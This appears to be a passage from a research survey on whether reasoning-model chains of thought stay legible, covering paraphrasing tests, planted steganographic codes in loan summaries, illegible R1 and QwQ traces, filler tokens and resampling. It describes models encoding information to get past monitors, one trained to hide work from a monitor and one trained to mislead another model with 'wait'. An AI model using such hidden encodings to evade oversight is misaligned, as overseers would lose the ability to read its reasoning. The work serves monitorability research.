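In these passages, paraphrasing introduced words that the model doesn't seem to use with their public meaning. A reader who took "This is wrong" at face value would think the model had found an error, but here the phrase seems to work more like a cue to check the result or try another method. Yet training on such paraphrases left accuracy on MATH nearly unchanged. A few examples can't establish how often this happened, but they show that accuracy can stay about the same even when the words mislead a reader. If the paraphraser could change "hang on" to "This is wrong" with little loss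 of accuracy, reinforcement learning could presumably make similar changes that wouldn't show up in the accuracy figures.

### Paraphrasing while the model reasons

The most direct test is to make the original model read paraphrases of its own text as it works. Roger tried this only in exploratory experiments, and the result was less favourable. The procedure seemed to distract the model. Even without paraphrasing, asking it to divide its thoughts into blocks lowered its accuracy on MATH by 7%.

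That fall is evidence that a small change in format can disturb a reasoning model. It can't be evidence of a code, because the wording was still the model's own. It also makes any further fall under paraphrasing hard to interpret.

In reply to a reader, Roger proposed a better control. Researchers would cut the model's own traces into marked blocks, train a model on them without any rewording, and only then paraphrase the blocks. Suppose this model solves 88% of problems when it gets its blocks back unchanged and 80% when it gets paraphrases. The division into blocks can't explain the eight-point difference, since it is present in both cases, but unfamiliar wording still could.

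Researchers could also train the model on paraphrased text until it adapted, but it might then learn a paraphrased version of the code. This is also the main objection to Roger's published experiment.

### Can a code survive paraphrasing?

Suppose the original model writes a numbered list when an equation comes next and a bulleted list otherwise. If the paraphraser turns every numbered list into a bulleted one and vice versa, bulleted lists will precede equations. A new model can learn that pattern just as easily. The same would happen if the paraphraser always replaced "ledger" with "accounts" and "register" with "logbook". Accuracy would stay the same because the paraphrase would preserve the code in a different form.

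The objection is much weaker when the original model reads the paraphrase. That model learned to treat "register" as a sign of an odd total, but nothing in its training would have taught it to treat "logbook" the same way. Consistently replacing one word with the other should therefore break the code for the original model, even though a new model could learn the altered code.

Roger replied that his paraphraser probably didn't work like a consistent swap. If it always writes bulleted lists, or picks a style at random, a list no longer indicates what comes next. He had given it rules that made the style more uniform and had let it choose its words partly at random, so the same expression could come out differently each time. The paraphrases he had read seemed fairly standardised, but he agreed that it was unclear how close they were to a consistent swap.

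In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026), Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues tested how well paraphrasing removes codes planted by researchers. They trained a Qwen model to summarise loan applications and, separately, to accept or reject applicants from the summary alone. The correct decision depended entirely on whether the applicant was English or Welsh, which the summary indicated in code. The financial details alone were enough to get only about 70% of decisions right.

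The paraphraser was tested with two sets of instructions, a mild version adapted from Roger's and one that explicitly told it to disrupt any hidden signal. The table shows how often the model still made the correct decision after paraphrasing. Before paraphrasing, it was right every time.

| How the summary encoded nationality | Mild paraphrase | Aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lower case | 100% | 61% |
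| Numbered or dashed lists | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral summary or sceptical memo | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% |

The mild paraphrase left five of the six codes at least partly usable because the paraphraser kept many of the signals in place. Consistently swapping each signal for another would not explain this result, since the model reading the paraphrases was the same one that had learned the original code.

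The last two codes depend on the summary's content, so even a perfect paraphrase would preserve them. They matter for monitoring but are less relevant to whether words keep their public meanings, since a summary can be selective or slanted in ordinary English. The choice between "employment" and "job" is much closer to the "ledger" and "register" example. The mild paraphrase weakened that code without removing it.

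The aggressive paraphrase disrupted the first three codes more effectively, but it also damaged the content. A language model that compared originals with paraphrases judged that 12% to 24% of the summaries had lost or changed relevant information, depending on the code. One paraphrase changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly expenses of the same amount, and another changed "12 years" to "a decade and a half". On summaries without a code, a separate model's accuracy on applicants it should have rejected fell from 67% to 59%, because vaguer language hid some of the reasons for rejecting them.

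Anwar and colleagues argue that this makes both outcomes of Anthropic's test ambiguous. Unchanged accuracy could mean that there was no code or that the code survived, and lower accuracy could mean that the paraphraser removed a code or damaged the reasoning. But they planted their codes deliberately, and they acknowledge that codes arising in reinforcement learning might be noisier and easier to disrupt. They also used loan summaries and a different paraphraser, so their experiment shows that paraphrasing can fail to remove a code, but not that it failed on Claude's traces.

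### Roger's bound of seven points

Roger accepted that the paraphrases might have left part of a code intact, and he estimated how much the code could have contributed even so. Let $C$ be the number of percentage points that the code adds to accuracy, and $f$ the fraction of this contribution that paraphrasing removes. The gap between training on originals and training on paraphrases is then

$$\text{gap}=f\,C,\qquad\text{so}\qquad C=\frac{\text{gap}}{f}$$

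He wrote that he would be very surprised if paraphrasing had broken less than about 20% of the link between the form of the text and the reasoning. If this fraction, $f$, is at least 0.2, the contribution is at most five times the gap, or roughly 7 points. He didn't find this very alarming, because reasoning adds more than 50 points in total. A gap of 5 points in a future model would worry him much more, because the contribution could then be as large as 25 points.

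The bound depends heavily on the 20%:

| Fraction of the code's contribution removed | Contribution implied by a 1.4-point gap |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.4 points |
| 50% | 2.8 points |
| 20% | 7 points |
| 10% | 14 points |
| 5% | 28 points |

Roger based this figure on how much the paraphrases he read seemed to standardise the text. But a paraphraser can change most of a text and leave the one feature that matters. In the loan experiment, each code raised accuracy from about 70% to 100%. The mild paraphrase removed none of that 30-point gain for three of the codes, 13% of it for the lists, about half for the choice between "employment" and "job", and all of it for the choice between active and passive sentences. Four of the six codes lost less than Roger's minimum of 20%, and two of those four are in the form of the text, the kind he was trying to rule out. His own paraphraser may have done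 better, since it had detailed rules for mathematical text, but nobody has tested this by planting codes in Claude's traces.

The calculation also assumes that breaking a fifth of the links removes a fifth of the benefit. A model that repeated each hidden fact five times could lose one copy without losing accuracy. A fragile code would cause the opposite error, because losing a fifth of the signs might make the rest useless, and the bound would then be too high.

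The formula also multiplies sampling error by five. With 1,500 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about one point. If the two errors were independent, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about −1.4 to 4.2 points, and five times the upper end is 21. The real interval is probably narrower because both models attempted the same questions.

The gap may also include effects unrelated to a code. *Shape of Thought* reports that a language model learned better from human-written reasoning after a paraphraser made its style closer to the model's own. Suppose Roger's paraphrases added 3 points because they were easier to learn from, while removing a code subtracted 4.4. The gap would still be 1.4 points, but the bound would be 7 instead of 22. Clumsy paraphrases would have the opposite effect and make a code seem more useful than it was.

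A new model might also fail to learn the code from 10,000 examples. The copy trained on the original traces would then have no advantage, even if the code had been useful to the model that developed it. Comparing that copy with the original reasoning model would help. If they solved the same problems equally well, either the copy had learned the code or the code wasn't needed.

Even if the bound is right, more than 14% of the reasoning could be hidden while accounting for only 7 of the 50 points. Roger noted that a small amount of visible reasoning might produce most of the benefit. If a rough outline in plain English were enough for 43 points, a great deal of hidden reasoning could produce the other seven.

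### Do models notice a paraphrase?

When the original model is given a paraphrase, its accuracy might fall because it detects the edit and changes its behavior. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four open reasoning models (GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B) can detect such edits on science questions, general exam questions and competition mathematics.

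In one experiment, each model received the first half of a trace it had written earlier and had to complete it. For a random half of the problems, a paraphraser had reworded the text. The prompt warned that somebody might have modified the trace, and the model had to say whether this had happened along with its answer. On paraphrased traces, the accuracy of these judgments was close to the 50% expected from guessing and often below it, with few significant differences.

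In another experiment, the researchers told the models that one step in a completed trace was a paraphrase and asked them to find it. On the general exam questions, all four models found it only a few percent of the time. They were much better at finding an irrelevant sentence about the Amazon rainforest, which they did 42.5% to 89.5% of the time, so misunderstanding the task doesn't fully explain their poor results on paraphrases. Kimi once found a paraphrased step because the trace had dismissed all the other options with the same "This means" formula.

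These results make it unlikely that open models often recognise a paraphrase as tampering and respond to it deliberately. But unfamiliar text could make a model's predictions worse even if the model never reports anything unusual. Napa and colleagues measured whether models reported the edits, and did not compare their accuracy with and without paraphrasing. Anthropic's exploratory result suggests that accuracy can fall even when there is no tampering to notice, since Claude became less accurate when it had to divide its own thoughts into blocks.

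The results may not extend to traces full of drifted words. The paraphraser in this study had mostly readable text, so its version may have resembled the original. Rewriting a passage of "disclaim illusions" in clean English would change it much more, and a model might notice the change more easily. Napa and colleagues also couldn't test the leading closed models, whose developers don't let outsiders edit the reasoning.

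Accuracy could therefore fall because the paraphrase is off-distribution for the model. To control for this, researchers could make two paraphrases of the same trace that differ only in whether they keep the suspicious words. Both would be about equally unfamiliar to the model, so if accuracy fell only when those words changed, unfamiliar style would be a poor explanation. Researchers could then use the single-word tests in section 4 to examine each word separately.

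### If accuracy stays the same

If the paraphraser would have disrupted a code, unchanged accuracy is evidence that the code doesn't help much on the tested problems. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, those were mathematics problems with correct solutions and relatively generous limits on reasoning length. A model under more pressure to be brief would benefit more from packing information into its wording, and Roger agreed that shorter traces would be worth testing.

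The result is much weaker evidence about individual words. A model solving a mathematics problem rarely has a reason to write about its grader, so paraphrasing its trace would hardly test words like "watchers". Even in a task where such words appeared, a hidden meaning that mattered only occasionally would barely change average accuracy, as in section 4.

A cue can also keep working after it is paraphrased. If "hang on" triggers a check in the original model, a new model can learn to check its work after "This is wrong", and the two models will be equally accurate. A reader could not then rely on either phrase to tell whether the model had found an error. Roger considers small departures from ordinary usage like this much less dangerous than a model that can think about one thing while its trace is about another. That priority is reasonable for his purpose, but his experiment therefore tests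 for a code large enough to affect performance, and a reader who wants to know what "watchers" refers to needs different evidence.

### If accuracy falls

A fall in accuracy could come from a code, a lost cue, unfamiliar text or damaged content. Drifted words add a further complication, because the paraphraser has to decide what they mean. Suppose a trace contains "the watchers may check this", and the original model uses "watchers" for the program that grades it. The paraphraser might do any of four things:

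| Paraphraser's version | What happened to "watchers" | Likely effect on the answer | Mistake a researcher could make |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The watchers could inspect this" | It stayed the same | None | Concluding that the word has its public meaning |
| "The grader may check this" | The paraphraser worked out the new meaning and made it public | None | Concluding that the original was readable at face value |
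| "Onlookers may see this" | The paraphraser took the word in its ordinary sense | The model may behave as if no grader will check | Concluding that the trace contains a code |
| "This needs care" | The reference to an observer disappeared | The model may stop considering who will check | Blaming the style of the paraphrase |

The second version is the easiest to overlook. The paraphraser has silently corrected the drift, so the new trace is readable and leads to the same answer, but people monitoring the original model still see "watchers" and may think of the managers. The third version reveals hidden load, but that load comes from a shifted sense, not a code. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by accuracy alone, so they should also record what the paraphraser wrote in place of each suspicious word.

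The paraphraser is more likely to make such mistakes when a trace contains many drifted words, because it has to guess more often. When words like "illusions" and "disclaim" appear in a passage that no longer reads as a sentence, the paraphraser may delete them as noise or invent a meaning for them. If accuracy then falls, a person has to compare the original with the paraphrase to find out whether the deleted words carried information or the invented meaning misled the model.

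## What does cutting or corrupting part of the trace show?

When a trace contains a strange phrase like "disclaim illusions", researchers can test whether the words matter without guessing what they mean. They can cut the passage out, or stop the trace just before it, and see whether the model still answers correctly. They can also corrupt a passage, for example by changing the numbers in one step. If accuracy falls, the passage seems to have been useful. But a cut nearly always removes other things too, such as later calculations or a statement of the final answer.

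### Illegible traces and faulty servers

Arun Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tested 14 models on GPQA-Diamond science questions without the multiple-choice options. Ten were reasoning models: R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3-235B and six Claude models. GPT-4o scored how illegible their traces were. Text that scored 3 contained some condensed prose, and text that scored above 5 was fairly hard to follow.

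All the reasoning models except Claude sometimes wrote illegible traces, but they always returned to readable text for the answer. The illegible parts usually came late in the trace. R1 had an average score of 4.30, and one of its traces on a chemistry question includes "Mom likes y'all base abstracts". DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1, almost never wrote illegible text, so Jose thought outcome-based reinforcement learning was the likely cause.

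Some of this text probably came from faulty servers instead. Jose ran R1 through OpenRouter, which passes requests to competing hosting companies. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026) that a badly configured server can make R1 produce "token soup", which looks almost like words picked at random from its vocabulary. To test this, nostalgebraist repeated Jose's experiment with the same code and the same 100 questions, three traces each, but used the hosting company Novita instead of Targon.

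| | Targon (Jose) | Novita (repeat) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

None of the Novita traces scored above 5, but 60 of the Targon traces scored 7 or more. On the questions where Targon's traces averaged at least 7, R1 was wrong 78% of the time through Targon and 48% through Novita.

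The accuracy figures help show which server was at fault, because a damaged copy of R1 is unlikely to be better at science than an intact one. Hosting companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, and Jose recalled that the servers with legible traces were those marked as compressed. But as far as nostalgebraist could tell, Targon and Novita used the same type of compression. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 itself, so there is no official version to compare them with.

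Jose accepted the argument that bad server setups had contaminated his results, and said he should have checked how capable the model was on each company's servers. He thought the Qwen results were less affected, but wasn't confident. Another researcher also had trouble reproducing R1's illegibility and found that the scores varied between graders. The graders may have penalised Chinese words that made sense in context.

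Server problems can't explain everything strange in reasoning traces. OpenAI released the o3 traces that contain "watchers" and "illusions", so those traces didn't come from OpenRouter's hosting companies. Schoen also objects to blaming each strange trace on a separate configuration problem, since such explanations only work after the fact and couldn't have predicted the foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex's traces.

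### Cutting QwQ's traces

Jose tested whether the illegible text was useful to QwQ. He cut each trace at the first chunk of about 5,000 characters that scored 6 or more for illegibility, prefilled the earlier part, and made the model answer without further reasoning. Incorrect answers increased by 36%. For example, if QwQ had got 50 of 100 questions wrong with full traces, it would now get 68 wrong. The result was similar with chunks of 500 characters.

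Jose concluded that the illegible portions were useful to the model, but the cut also removed any legible text that came after them. A reader of his results gave an example in which a model has to add 43, 29, 86 and 12. It adds 43 and 29 to get 72, writes "marinade marinade", adds 86 to get 158, writes "marinade" a few more times, and reaches 170. Cutting this trace at the first "marinade" leaves the model with 72 and two numbers still to add, so it will probably make more mistakes even if "marinade" did nothing.

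The missing control is to cut legible traces at the same point. Suppose QwQ writes many pairs of 40,000-character traces, each pair on the same question, and in each pair one trace becomes illegible after 25,000 characters while the other stays legible. Researchers would cut both after 25,000 characters and make the model answer. If wrong answers rose from 50 to 68 per 100 for the traces that became illegible and from 50 to 66 for the legible ones, losing the later reasoning would explain most of the increase, whether or not that reasoning was legible. If they rose only to 54 for the legible traces, the illegible text would look more useful, although the model might also have been further from an answer when its text became illegible.

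The two groups should come from the same questions, because Jose found more illegible text on harder ones even after adjusting for length. The control also measures the effect of stopping a model mid-reasoning, which could lower accuracy by itself. Letting QwQ continue after the cut didn't avoid this problem, because it very often wrote at least as much again.

Even this control wouldn't isolate the effect of the strange words. Researchers could do that by deleting only those words and comparing the result with deleting the same number of ordinary ones. The reader who gave the "marinade" example expected that deleting the strange words would reduce accuracy only a little. Jose replied that it is hard to know which words to delete. Someone editing a passage of o3's gibberish might delete "watchers" as noise if they hadn't seen the word in other traces.

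Deleting words also leaves off-distribution text. Roger suggested training a new model on the edited traces, as he had done with paraphrases, and gave a 90% chance that accuracy would fall by no more than 3%. Jose predicted a larger fall for traces as illegible as o3's, but he had not run such an experiment.

### Does illegible reasoning work better?

If QwQ had developed a private language that was better for reasoning than English, its illegible traces should be more accurate than its legible ones. Jose collected 100 traces for each question and compared legibility with correctness among traces of the same question, which controls for the question's difficulty. The average correlation was 0.061, so legibility accounted for less than half a percent of the variation in correctness.

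The correlation was positive for some questions and negative for others, so it could hide real effects in opposite directions. It also doesn't show what caused them. For example, QwQ might write illegibly mostly when it is stuck. The illegible text could sometimes help it recover, but those traces would still be no more accurate than traces where it never got stuck.

Jose made the related point about R1 that illegible text could help a model while being less useful than the readable text it might have written. nostalgebraist agreed that the comparison of servers had only tested whether the illegible text was less useful than readable text. nostalgebraist also suspected that R1's gibberish was no better than stopping the trace, but this was just a hunch.

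### Vestigial reasoning

Jose favors an explanation called "vestigial reasoning", which he credits to Caleb Biddulph. In this account, training reinforces every word in a successful attempt, including words that helped only by prompting the model to take the next step. Those words can remain useful after they stop expressing any reasoning.

In an invented example, a model often writes "let me check the sign" before redoing a calculation. Perhaps the word "check" is enough to trigger the recalculation. The rest of the phrase can then change during training without affecting the reward, until the model writes "illusions check vantage" and redoes the calculation just as reliably. The new phrase is left over from one that made sense, and it is now what section 1 calls a cue.

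Jose explains why the surrounding words might change by pointing to work suggesting that a small share of words matters most in this kind of training. These tend to be the words that lead from one line of reasoning to the next. Ignoring the training signal from the most predictable 80% of tokens can improve performance. Training might therefore preserve the connecting words but not the text around them.

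The hypothesis fits both of Jose's results on QwQ. Cutting the illegible text should lower accuracy because it removes the triggers, and illegible traces should be no more accurate than legible ones because the reasoning they trigger is the same. But the results would look the same if the strange words had no effect and only the legible words among them helped the model. Replacing only the strange words with filler of the same length would help distinguish these possibilities. If accuracy stayed the same, the strange words either had no effect or only gave the model room to compute. If accuracy fell, the particular words were probably triggering something, unless the filler itself disrupted the model.

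### Filler that contains no reasoning

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested whether meaningless text can help models that weren't trained to use it. They gave 13 large models ten solved examples and told them to answer immediately, without reasoning. In one condition, the numbers from 1 to 100 appeared between each question and its answer, in both the examples and the test. The numbers were the same every time, so they contained no information about any particular problem. The table shows accuracy without and with the numbers for four of the models.

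| Model | Arithmetic in several steps | Multiplication of four-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on the arithmetic, but this figure is less reliable. The researchers couldn't insert text into that model's response, so they had it write the numbers itself, which may have biased the comparison.

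Filler can therefore improve some models' answers, although the gains were small compared with those from ordinary reasoning. The simplest explanation is that extra tokens let the model do more computation, but the content of the filler also mattered. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds, including digits of pi and names of animals. The kinds that most reduced Qwen3-235B's accuracy on multiplication when the prompt had no solved examples helped the most when it had five or ten. For Qwen3.5-397B, lists of animals, fruits or colours reduced accuracy on multiplication from about 90% to almost zero, because the model stopped using the short answer format and wrote long outputs.

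In one experiment, the researchers prevented the filler from drawing on any earlier text, including the question, but Qwen3-235B's multiplication still improved. In that setting, the model can't have used the filler to work on the problem, so the filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model distributed its attention.

The same researchers tested whether a model would hide work on one problem in its trace for another. They trained Qwen3-235B on pairs of maths problems, with a separate trace for each problem. The reward depended on the second answer, and a monitor penalised anything in the first trace that related to the second problem. The model answered 96.5% of the second problems correctly. Deleting the first trace lowered this to 94.4%, but replacing the whole trace with a single random token restored the accuracy. The drop therefore came from leaving that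 position empty, rather than from removing hidden work.

In another experiment by Baherwani and colleagues, training gave "wait" a function that a reader would misunderstand. They rewarded the model for answering correctly and penalised it when a base model could get the right answer from the same trace. The trained model learned to state the correct answer early, write "wait" or "however", and continue with false reasoning to a wrong conclusion. The base model followed the false reasoning, while the trained model still gave the first answer. The researchers think it used the word to find that answer. A reader would take "wait" to introduce a correction, but in these traces it comes just after the correct answer. Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for misleading another one, so this result doesn't show how models usually use "wait".

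### Models that repeat the last answer

The base model may have made its mistake by repeating the answer stated in the trace. Some models do this regardless of the reasoning before the answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found that this can distort the results of corruption tests.

Garcia used written solutions to grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark, which end with a sentence such as "The answer is 24." He corrupted the first, middle or last third of each solution by changing numbers and swapping operations, then asked a model for the answer. He repeated the test with the answer sentence removed. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B, a small model that solved only 6% of the problems when it wasn't given a written solution.

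| Part corrupted | Answer stated at the end | Answer sentence removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 96% |
| First third | 98% | 94% |
| Middle third | 97% | 90% |
| Last third | 21% | 92% |

Corrupting the last third of the trace lowered accuracy by 76 points when the answer sentence was present, but by only 4 points once that sentence was removed. The large drop in the first column therefore doesn't show that the model's essential reasoning happens at the end. On another set of problems, where the solutions didn't restate the answer at the end and later steps depended on quantities defined at the start, corrupting the first third mattered more. It lowered Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80% to 3%, while corrupting the last third lowered it only to 70%.

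Garcia also varied the steps and the stated answer separately. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| | Correct answer stated | Wrong answer stated |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100% | 35.3% |
| Corrupted steps | 98.7% | 4.7% |

Corrupting the steps made almost no difference when the stated answer was correct. When the stated answer was wrong, the model repeated it 64.7% of the time, even though every step before it was correct.

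Larger models seem to do this less. When a wrong answer followed correct steps, Qwen 2.5-7B never gave the right answer and Mistral-7B gave it 2% of the time, compared with 39% for Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) and 94% for Qwen 2.5-32B. But the wrong answer was worded more strongly for the two 7B models than for the larger ones, so size may not explain the whole gap.

When a researcher removes the answer sentence, the replacement can evidently be a strong cue, even if it is meant as a harmless placeholder. In one version, Garcia replaced the answer sentence with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." Qwen 2.5-7B then gave its answer with the wrong sign in 94 of 100 cases. A more neutral sentence avoided most of these sign errors, but accuracy was still only 27%, compared with 61% when the solutions stated the answer.

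These models were reading finished solutions that they hadn't written. A step can be essential for working out an answer but unnecessary for a model that reads that answer two lines later. Garcia measured models as they wrote their own solutions and found that fewer than 5% of the answers were settled early, which is consistent with this.

QwQ may also have made extra mistakes because the cuts removed its stated answers. R1's "Mom likes y'all" passage ends with the final answer in a box, and Jose found words from the final answer scattered through other illegible text. If QwQ's illegible passages also contained its answers, cutting them would remove text that the model could have copied. A control that kept the first stated answer and deleted everything around it would measure how much of the 36% this explains.

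### Shuffled words

A trace can also help a reader even when it has no stated answer or coherent argument. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) had one model write the reasoning for a question, disrupted the order of the text in various ways, then gave it to the same model or another one and asked for the answer.

One of their methods would split the sentence "The ledger shows 40 crates sold, so 60 are left" into groups of three words and shuffle the groups, which might give "so 60 are / left / The ledger shows / 40 crates sold". The argument is gone, but a reader could still guess that the answer is 60. The table gives accuracy for one pair of models on 1,500 questions from the general exam benchmark MMLU-Pro and 600 from MATH-Hard, a set of difficult maths problems.

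| Text given to the model | MMLU-Pro | MATH-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| All words shuffled | 69.6% | 36.8% |
| Groups of three words shuffled | 78.3% | 57.3% |
| Sentences shuffled | 83.5% | 70.8% |
| Reasoning in its original order | 84.2% | 72.3% |

Wang and Wei measure how much short groups help by comparing them with shuffled words and shuffled sentences:

$$\mathrm{GR}(n)=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}(n)-\mathrm{Acc}(\text{words shuffled})}{\mathrm{Acc}(\text{sentences shuffled})-\mathrm{Acc}(\text{words shuffled})}$$

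$\mathrm{Acc}(n)$ is the accuracy with groups of $n$ words. For MMLU-Pro this gives (78.3 − 69.6) / (83.5 − 69.6), or about 0.63, so three-word groups recovered nearly two-thirds of the benefit of keeping whole sentences. Maths problems often needed five-word groups to recover half the benefit, probably because a calculation takes more than three words to write.

Several controls make simpler explanations less likely:

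- **Copying the answer.** Removing every sentence that declared the answer made little or no difference. When the researchers removed more and more text from the end, accuracy fell gradually, with no sudden drop.
- **Matching words to an option.** Replacing words from the correct option with words from a wrong one lowered accuracy, but the model chose that wrong option only about 6–8% of the time.
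- **Being on the right topic.** Wikipedia passages on the same topic and of similar length gave almost no benefit.
- **Ignoring word order in general.** Shuffling the question in the same way did much more damage, so the models weren't simply good at reading shuffled text.

The first control's result is mostly compatible with Garcia's. In Garcia, Qwen 2.5-3B also did almost as well without the answer sentence when the steps were intact. A model may follow a stated answer when there is one and use the other words when there isn't. The results do conflict for Qwen 2.5-7B, which depended much more on the answer sentence. Wang and Wei used newer models and mostly multiple-choice questions, where the answer may be easier to recognise from scattered clues.

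Wang and Wei conclude that a finished trace helps mainly through its words and the short combinations they appear in. This weakens the inference from "the trace helped" to "the model followed the argument", but it doesn't show that the words have lost their public meanings, since "40 crates sold" means the same thing wherever it appears. The order of the steps may also have mattered a great deal for the model that wrote them.

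### Which steps change the answer?

The studies of finished text leave open which steps mattered to a model as it was writing. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, estimated this by resampling, much as Bogdan and colleagues did in *Thought Anchors*, and then tested whether a reader could identify the important steps from the text. They define a step's importance as its advantage:

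$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

Here $s$ is the text so far and $a$ is the next step. $V(s)$ is the probability that the model reaches the trace's original final answer if it continues from $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is that probability after it has also written $a$. Du and colleagues estimated these probabilities from 50 continuations at each point.

One trace on a geometry problem contains two similar remarks. "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup" had no effect on the probability of the final answer. A later remark, "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A," raised that probability from about 52% to 94% because it led the model to a wrong sign.

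Du and colleagues call a step consequential if they can be 95% confident that it changed the probability by more than 0.1. Only about 2% of steps were consequential in the traces of Qwen3-1.7B without its long reasoning mode. They asked language models to find these steps, trained "critics" to do the same, and scored both by average precision, on which random guessing would get about 0.02. Even a perfect judge couldn't score 1, because 50 continuations give only a rough estimate of a step's advantage. They therefore estimated the highest achievable score by using half of the continuations to predict the results of the other half.

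| | Traces with a wrong answer | Traces with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained critics' average precision | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Estimated maximum | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Consequential steps among the critics' top 0.5% | 55–60% | 8–16% |
| Estimated maximum | 61–62% | 72% |

The best judge without special training scored about a ninth of the maximum. Training helped, but mostly with traces that ended in a wrong answer. Du and colleagues suggest that these traces may be easier to judge because the model often invents an answer in the last step, which a critic can learn to spot. Larger critics did little better than small ones.

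Someone who reads a correct solution therefore has little chance of telling which steps led to the answer. But both remarks about errors in the geometry problem can mean what they appear to mean, even though only one led to a mistake that mattered. The reader's difficulty therefore isn't evidence that the words have changed meaning.

A step with zero advantage can still be necessary. If a model always writes "100 minus 40 is 60" at a certain point, the step has zero advantage because continuations sampled from just before it will include it too. But deleting the step and preventing the model from writing it again could still make the answer wrong. Resampling measures whether a step made the answer more or less likely, so it can miss a step the model needs, which cutting can detect.

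### A word can matter whatever it means

Suppose that after "the watchers may check this" is deleted from a trace, the model records the true value in a log 60% of the time instead of 80%. As in section 4's table of predictions, this drop could occur whether the model uses "the watchers" in its ordinary sense, in a shifted sense or as a cue. The drop therefore shows that the sentence affects what the model records, but it doesn't show who the watchers are.

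A cut that changes nothing is just as uninformative about what the words mean. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B stories about moral disputes and found at least one consequential step in 58% of its responses. When the prompt hinted at an answer, the figure fell to 15%, because the hint had usually determined the answer before the reasoning began. If a hint had already determined what the model would write in the log, deleting the sentence about watchers would have no effect, even if "watchers" had come to mean the grader.

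Corrupting the sentence is more informative if the change affects one possible meaning and not the other. A researcher could add "the managers never read this log" just before it. If the model then becomes less careful, "watchers" probably refers to the managers. If it becomes less careful only after the researcher adds that no program will grade the log, the word probably refers to the grader. Making the same edits in a trace without the sentence would show how much the added statements alone change the model's behavior. Swapping traces between questions also changes what the words could refer to, but it changes much else too.

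## Can another reader, or the model itself, make sense of the words?

If the words in a trace keep their public meanings, someone who knows only ordinary English should be able to follow the trace to the model's answer. Researchers can test this by showing part of a trace to another language model and asking it to guess the answer. The first model has already finished, so this test can't disturb its reasoning, as editing the trace might. Researchers can also ask a model what its own odd words mean, though its explanation may have little to do with how it uses them.

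### Guessing the answer from part of a trace

Sullivan and Koller used outside readers to compare two kinds of training. They started with small base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen series, which had been trained only to predict text. They then trained each on GSM8K's grade-school maths problems, either by outcome-based reinforcement learning or by having it imitate the worked solutions that come with the problems. They ran each combination of model and method with five random seeds, for 30 training runs in total.

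Each trained model then solved problems the researchers had held back. The researchers cut every trace at ten points, from the beginning to nine-tenths of the way through, and three small chat models guessed the final answer from each piece. In the paper's illustration, Sarah spends $12 on notebooks and $4 on pens, and a reader who has seen both amounts can guess that the answer is 16. The readers never saw the question, because they might otherwise have solved the problem without using the trace. A guess counted as a success if it matched the trained model's answer, even when that answer was wrong.

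The two kinds of training produced different accuracies, so Sullivan and Koller compared the best checkpoint from each run, and then checkpoints with similar accuracy. The last two rows of the table give the legibility of the reinforcement-trained traces minus that of the imitation-trained ones, so a negative number means the reinforcement-trained traces were harder to follow.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
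|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after imitation | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility difference, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Legibility difference, similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |

Each difference is the area under a curve that covers all the cuts, not a percentage of correct guesses, so the signs and relative sizes matter most. Readers had more trouble with the reinforcement-trained traces from Llama and Gemma, and the gap remained after matching for accuracy. For Qwen there was almost no difference.

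Sullivan and Koller think this is because Qwen had less to learn. Before training, in 41% of cases it answered correctly at first but then went on to invent and answer new problems, so its last answer, the one that counted, was wrong. In another 20% of cases its last answer was correct. Reinforcement learning could therefore raise its score a lot just by teaching it to stop. Llama and Gemma reached only 8% and 3% even when both kinds of success were counted, so they had to find new ways of solving the problems. The researchers suggest that new linguistic habits arise as a side effect of that search. The results fit this explanation, but Qwen was the only one of the three models that already had most of the ability it needed, and it differed from the others in many other ways.

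### Sibling models and swapped traces

If every Llama run had learned the same new sense of a word, the traces would be hard for outsiders to follow but might not be for the other Llama runs. Sullivan and Koller tested for such shared habits by giving each model's traces to its siblings, the four other runs of the same base model with the same kind of training. For Llama and Gemma, reinforcement-trained siblings interpreted one another's traces less well than imitation-trained siblings did (−0.17 and −0.09), but for Qwen they did much better (+0.56). With accuracy matched, the differences were −0.15 for Llama, −0.14 for Gemma and +0.39 for Qwen.

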